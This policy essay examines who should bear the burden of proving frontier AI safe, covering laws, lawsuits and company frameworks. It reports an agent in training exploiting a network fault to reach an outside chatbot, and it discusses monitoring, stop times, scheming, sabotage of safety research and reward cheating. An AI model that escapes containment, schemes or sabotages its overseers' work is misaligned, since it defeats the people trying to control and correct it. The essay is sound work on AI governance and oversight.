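People who think developers should bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the mild form: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This form doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof. The strong form, in the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity.

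The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids everything, including the precautions it recommends, because refusing to act also creates risks. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

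Suppose the example agent would prevent 200 deaths a year in hospitals, with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that kills 5,000 people. Failures would kill 50 people a year on average, so withholding the agent would result in 150 more deaths a year on average than deploying it. A rule against any activity that may cause serious harm would forbid both deploying the agent and withholding it.

This defeats the strong principle as a general rule, but it is a weaker objection to a burden of proof for systems that could cause irreversible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Extinction is permanent, whereas a government can end a delay once better evidence arrives. However, deaths during the delay are also irreversible, so although irreversibility is a reason to give the catastrophe extra weight, it doesn't justify ignoring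 the harm from waiting.

### If nobody can make the case in time

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks whether a company with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work could make a convincing case that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below about 0.25%. If such AI arrives within four years, Greenblatt estimates a less than 20% chance that companies will meet this demanding standard.

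The case would have to cover theft, misalignment and misuse by insiders. To rule out theft, the company would need to protect its models from the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments, which experts widely consider very hard. It would also have to show that the model isn't scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming turns out well, and even then the chance of scheming would be around 3%.

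Getting from 3% to 0.25% requires a further twelvefold reduction. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model could provide it, but Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without crippling its ability to compete.

On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that AI would speed up safety research enough to add the equivalent of six years of work before the critical system arrives. But five of those years would come from AI that makes research ten times as fast, and somebody would first have to show that this AI wasn't sabotaging the results.

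Greenblatt also expects that companies that can't make the case will go ahead anyway, probably even if they believed they were running a 5% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. A company that stopped for years would no longer be at the front of the field. Greenblatt adds that an unusually responsible company perhaps shouldn't stop, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. This exception deserves suspicion, as Greenblatt partly concedes, because the leaders of less responsible companies will reason the same way about their own companies.

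The figures are one person's judgements, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them being exact. A company has to succeed against theft, scheming and insiders, and a 5% chance of failing against any one of them would be twenty times the limit. OpenAI's recent conduct is slight evidence against the prediction that companies won't stop. After Florida went to court in September 2026, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But Greenblatt is talking about a pause of many years.

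One response is that companies should wait until they can make the case, however long that takes. This is what it means for developers to bear the burden of proof, and *Taking control* accepts that they might need to find entirely new approaches before they can produce enough evidence. But a long pause would be hard to achieve. Greenblatt thinks it would need strong government action or agreement among all the main developers, and considers both unlikely soon, although clear evidence of a misaligned system could change that.

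The other response is to demand the best safety case the developer can make. The developer would estimate the risk honestly, use the best known safeguards and publish its findings. Greenblatt leans this way, and would rather researchers look for clear evidence of danger than build tests whose bad results wouldn't change anyone's decision. An honest estimate of a 5% risk is more useful than a safety case that nobody believes. But this demand sets no limit on the risk. If the best known safeguards leave a 10% chance of disaster, a developer that uses them still meets the demand.

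The better response depends on the harm. Requiring the best safety case that current methods allow is sensible when a society can repair the damage, and the requirement will get stricter as methods improve. But when the harm is permanent loss of control, the same requirement would let developers deploy a system even if no good methods exist for showing that it is safe.

### Burdens that grow with capability

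Several proposals fall between requiring developers to prove everything and requiring them to prove nothing. The simplest makes the burden heavier as systems become more capable, so most developers never have to prove anything. But capability is hard to measure before anyone has tested the system. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable systems with the same amount of computing. An early version of a California bill addressed this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with the threshold amount of computing in 2024.

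Another way to adjust the burden is a rebuttable presumption, which the law treats as true until someone disproves it. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues explain, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but its developer may argue that the model is an exception. This saves the regulator effort in ordinary cases and leaves the developer, who has the best information, to explain the unusual ones.

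Presumptions can also change with events. A regulator could presume an agent safe enough for hospital work if it has passed a set of outside tests, and reverse the presumption if the agent attacks a real system. In a lawsuit, a presumption can help a victim who has no access to the developer's records. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the company disproved the link. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the directive in early 2025.

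### Strict liability and insurance

Weil would let developers deploy a system without first proving it safe, but would hold them strictly liable for any harm that results from its inherently dangerous nature, meaning they would pay however careful they had been. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting, which are uncommon and remain risky even when everybody takes reasonable care. Some object that this would stifle innovation, but Weil argues that a system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable. Developers would also have a reason to invent safety measures that no regulator had thought of.

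The incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk completely, even though the safeguard would be worth $50 billion to society.

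Weil's remedy is to make developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If such accidents are 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe in the example, a court would have to add about $50 billion to the damages for each one. That would restore the incentive, but only if smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe and judges can estimate how close they came to it.

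Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with cover that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to write an affordable policy before deploying the system. In effect, this brings back proof before sale, but a private company with its own money at stake would judge the proof. An insurer could refuse a careless developer without waiting for a law to define carelessness.

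But insurers care about losses only up to the limit of the policy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the largest amount of insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues stress that the cap does not limit the damage. The gap between insurance and damage may be wider for AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, cites a statement by Anthropic to prospective investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Strict liability with insurance therefore works well for hospital outages and data theft, but poorly for anything that would bankrupt the insurers.

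### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

California nearly put some of these ideas into law with Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that the bill's first version used the term "positive safety determination" to mean a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. By May, the bill required developers who couldn't reasonably exclude dangerous abilities to write a safety plan that "provides reasonable assurance" of preventing critical harms.

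In August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the supporters' explanation that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a report that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

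Reasonable assurance concerns what the developer can justifiably claim about the result, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose a company runs every test known to the field and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. It has taken reasonable care without gaining reasonable assurance. AI safety is in roughly this position today, so the amendment removed the assurance requirement where it would have had the most effect.

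The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set binding requirements for developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also had to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. A court might have found that releasing a model with unknown abilities was itself an unreasonable risk.

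But the state's attorney general would have had to bring that case, and Calvin explains that civil penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. So the state had to prove that the developer had breached its duty to be careful. Weil had already pointed out the same weakness in the stronger wording, "reasonable assurance". If nobody has thought of a better safety method, a prosecutor will find it extremely hard to show that the developer's method failed to provide that assurance. If a developer may deploy without anyone's approval, a statute can set a demanding standard and still leave the burden of proof with the public.

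The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Asking a court to stop development

Where legislatures haven't put the burden of proof on developers, it falls on the people who want them to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want an order that bars the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and from letting AI direct research towards such systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

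Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the suit relies on a California law against unfair competition. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The groups also allege that they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

The groups try to meet their burden of proof largely with the companies' own statements. The complaint cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. It also lists incidents from 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

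The incidents are much better evidence than Amodei's figure. His figure concerns the whole future of AI, so we can infer little from it about the harm that any one company's next model would do. Also, if courts can use frank warnings like his to help shut a company down, its lawyers will advise against giving them, and the public will lose one of its few sources of information about the risk.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial, but thinks it will be much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole field of technology. According to Calvin, existing California law allows such an order only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The evidence on that point may well be inconclusive, and if it is, the side that brought the claim loses in a civil case.

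Other plaintiffs are asking for orders that would shift the burden of proof. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If the states won, OpenAI would have to prove alignment before developing such models. But no developer can meet the standard that "ensure" sets today, so the order might amount to a ban until someone asked the court to interpret it. Florida has made a milder request, that OpenAI develop no new models without outside oversight. That order could work immediately, though the overseer would still need to know how much evidence to require. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request.

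## What laws and companies demand in 2026

The laws on highly capable AI require developers to produce evidence of safety, but mostly let them decide how convincing that evidence must be. A developer has to write down its own standard, disclose it and keep to it.

| Regime | Who must show safety | Evidence | Threshold | Who checks | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A safety framework, and a report on each model before release | Risk that the developer has defined as acceptable | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or restrictions on the model |
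| California, SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A published framework, and a report on each new model | The developer's own | State officials, mostly after release | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer; assessors and auditors must meet conditions | Independent assessments and audits | None for models | Designated assessors and registered auditors | No ban on deployment |
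| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | The developer's own | A new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls and an outside audit | Each company's own minimum standards | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | No legal penalty |

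### Laws that enforce the developer's own standard

Companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must give the AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They decide in advance what risk they will accept, and report on each model before releasing it in Europe. Companies don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the Office has had the power to impose fines.

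OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both the EU Code and SB 53. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. Reviewers found that DeepMind's scheming case lacked this kind of written statement about when it would stop being valid.

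But the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework specifies the harm and takes the setting into account, but it omits the other two parts of a safety claim, the tolerable probability and the required confidence. A regulator could show that OpenAI had not written a justification, but would struggle to show that a written one was inadequate.

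OpenAI is stricter about capability. It says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is the right way to handle uncertain evidence, and it would be even more useful if doubts about whether the safeguards work counted against deployment in the same way.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use as well as release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes it as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is meant to generate evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable plan when nobody knows the right standard, provided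 the evidence is available before a disaster happens.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, about the average of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. California's $1 million fine would be about ten minutes' revenue. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, delaying it by a month would cost about $400 million, as much as the fines for 400 violations of SB 53. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably deter such a company more than the fines do.

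SB 53 also penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A violation is much harder to prove when a company has promised to "consider" a pause than when it has promised to pause at a stated failure rate, so the law gives developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has a similar framework. So far, American states have adopted disclosure requirements and dropped attempts to prohibit deployment.

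### Assessors and auditors

Who checks developers matters more if they set their own standards, and two California laws from September 2026 address this. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explains that SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 sets rules on the registration, independence and transparency of AI auditors. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, would prefer Congress to make independent assessment compulsory nationwide. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and OpenAI can afford assessments that a smaller rival might not be able to.

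The White House Accord is the first arrangement to set a date for the leading American companies to hire an auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, when it had no deadlines. In early December they agreed that by 31 December they would form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to convene an independent board committee by the same date.

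An auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for a standard to audit against. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline and still deploy several new models before anyone audits it.

A compliance audit also answers a narrower question than a safety assessment. Suppose a company's standard allows deployment after 1,000 tests without a severe harm. An auditor could confirm that the company ran all 1,000 and reported them honestly. The example agent would still be nowhere near safe enough, because by the rule of three, the tests would allow a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 severe harms a day.

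In November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workspace on the company's premises and for rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This could give the assessors much better access than reviewers who see only published documents. However, OpenAI can still choose its assessors and decline to invite them back.

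### What the companies promise

In each company's own framework, the people who want to deploy a model have to convince leaders of the same company.

| Framework | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | No deployment; at the highest level, safeguards during development too |
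| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Published risk reports | A written argument that the risk is acceptable | Company leadership, with some outside review | Delay under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | A safety case once a model reaches a critical level of ability | Risk reduced to an acceptable level | Internal governance bodies | No release until the case is adequate |
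| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Scores on fixed sets of questions | Numerical pass marks | The company | More safeguards before deployment |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development for models with Critical capability, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy them. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI still applied the Critical level to a new model in September.

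Anthropic used to promise that it would not train a more capable model unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Version 3 of its policy no longer commits the company to this regardless of what others do. Instead, it introduced regular risk reports that set out what the models can do, how they could cause harm and why Anthropic considers the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier, similar report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Such reports are useful because readers can follow and challenge the reasoning, but readers can't compare "very low" with a limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million.

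xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, did publish numbers. Its 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects, and to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can tell whether a model has passed. But a 1 in 20 mark has all the weaknesses of red-team pass marks in general, and a model that lied in 49% of the honesty tests would be fit to deploy. These numbers describe performance on a test, and xAI would need a further argument to get from there to a probability of harm.

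### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a comparison of 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all 12 |
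|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company that adopted every good practice found in at least one of the frameworks would score 54% overall. This weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical, because some competitor has already made each of them. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can copy older industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

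The top scores were lowest for risk analysis, which suggests that the state of the science is part of the problem. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without any measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks, because they concentrated on a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of describing safeguards.

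The study scored what companies had written, so its scores would be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that ignores its promises. It also mainly scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and another group might have weighted them differently. Several companies have changed their frameworks since. Still, a framework that states no tolerance for risk, includes no search for unlisted dangers and puts nobody in charge of either would probably score poorly under any weighting.

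On 12 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry and others to develop them. Best practice does not yet exist in some of these areas, so a regulator can't fill every gap by ordering companies to adopt it.

### One model from evaluation to release

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

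After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had put at this level of capability. The designation meant stronger safeguards, including during development.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. According to Lehane, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it more widely, and the company monitored complete records of its work, including its private reasoning. Red teams attacked the safeguards, with the results described earlier. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 16 days after the first warning, and reserved the fullest access for approved defenders.

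The framework led OpenAI to slow down a valuable product on evidence of danger, before anyone had proved that the danger was real. It gave much less guidance at the last step. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, but the framework specifies no required rate, so that result could neither pass nor fail. OpenAI's leaders decided what "sufficiently minimized" meant. They may well have decided correctly, but an outsider who disagreed would have no agreed threshold to cite.

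### The September pause and the staged reviews

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI stopped again. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a task that involved searching for information when it found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

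This was a costly response to a leak that did little damage, so it is some evidence that OpenAI will stop when its containment fails. But an 11-day pause to repair a known fault is a much easier decision than an open-ended one. OpenAI knew what it had to fix and could tell when it had finished, whereas a company that can't tell whether its model is scheming wouldn't know when to end its pause.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The example agent would complete about 4,000 tasks in that time, compared with about a million in 2.5 hours. But if most of the delay in September came from working out what was happening before anyone gave the order, a faster control will save little time, and letting the monitor stop the job by itself would help more. The monitor now does this when it detects that a model has reached the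 internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The company is introducing safety cases to support these decisions, although in September it still called full safety cases an aspiration.

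During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, by its own account, alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replay past programming sessions to see how it would behave. After public release, the model encounters far more users and situations, some of them hostile, and protection has to depend more on alignment, automatic filters and later investigation.

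Isolation therefore weakens at each stage as more people are exposed, and safety depends more on alignment, which is harder to verify. This is hard to avoid, because an agent that can't act on anything is useless. By release, the model has had more safety training and testing than it had during research. But the review before internal deployment deserves at least as much attention as the one before public release, because that is when a model first leaves its isolated environment. A law that requires evidence only when a product reaches customers would not cover internal deployment.

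### When rivals go ahead

Several companies reserve the right to relax their own requirements if a competitor does. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's current policy makes a delay depend partly on whether the company believes it leads the field, so it has less reason to wait if it thinks it is behind.

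The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk, and it is fair for some kinds of misuse. A company that states it openly is more honest than one that promises to stop and then finds an excuse not to.

The clause leaves much of the judgment to the company that benefits from it. That company has to decide whether the rival's model is equally dangerous and has worse safeguards, often without being able to inspect either. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards. The clause can also weaken a law like SB 53, because a company whose framework lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's release may not violate anything by doing so.

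A narrower clause would keep most of the benefit. It could apply only to misuse, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own system less likely to escape control. It could also require the company to publish its comparison with the rival's model, have an outside assessor check it, and restore the old requirement once the rival improves its safeguards.

### A shared limit on capability

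Companies would need such clauses less if they all stopped at the same point. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a stated milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards at each limit. They did not specify exactly where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass it.

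Pachocki's measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, its loss is

−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

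Unlike the computing thresholds in most laws, perplexity also reflects gains from better methods. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. OpenAI published its perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors.

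Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when they learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, would be easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

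The last of these objections is the most serious. A developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit and make up the difference in the second, reinforcement learning. A model can also learn to cheat in that stage if it gets rewards for tasks it hasn't done properly. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore make models somewhat less trustworthy without making them less capable.

The proposal is more promising if perplexity serves only as an early warning. A developer could measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and crossing the threshold would trigger a review while the developer can still stop without losing much. Whether the model could go further would then depend on tests of the finished version. Outsiders would need to measure perplexity on text the developer hadn't seen, since the developer could otherwise choose text that its model predicts badly.

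Even a perfect measure of capability would determine only when developers have to produce evidence. The other half of the proposal is a milestone for monitoring, which determines how good that evidence has to be, and nobody has defined it yet. Developers would also need assurance that agreeing on a limit won't break competition law, now that AI users have sued four of them over an earlier public agreement to slow down.
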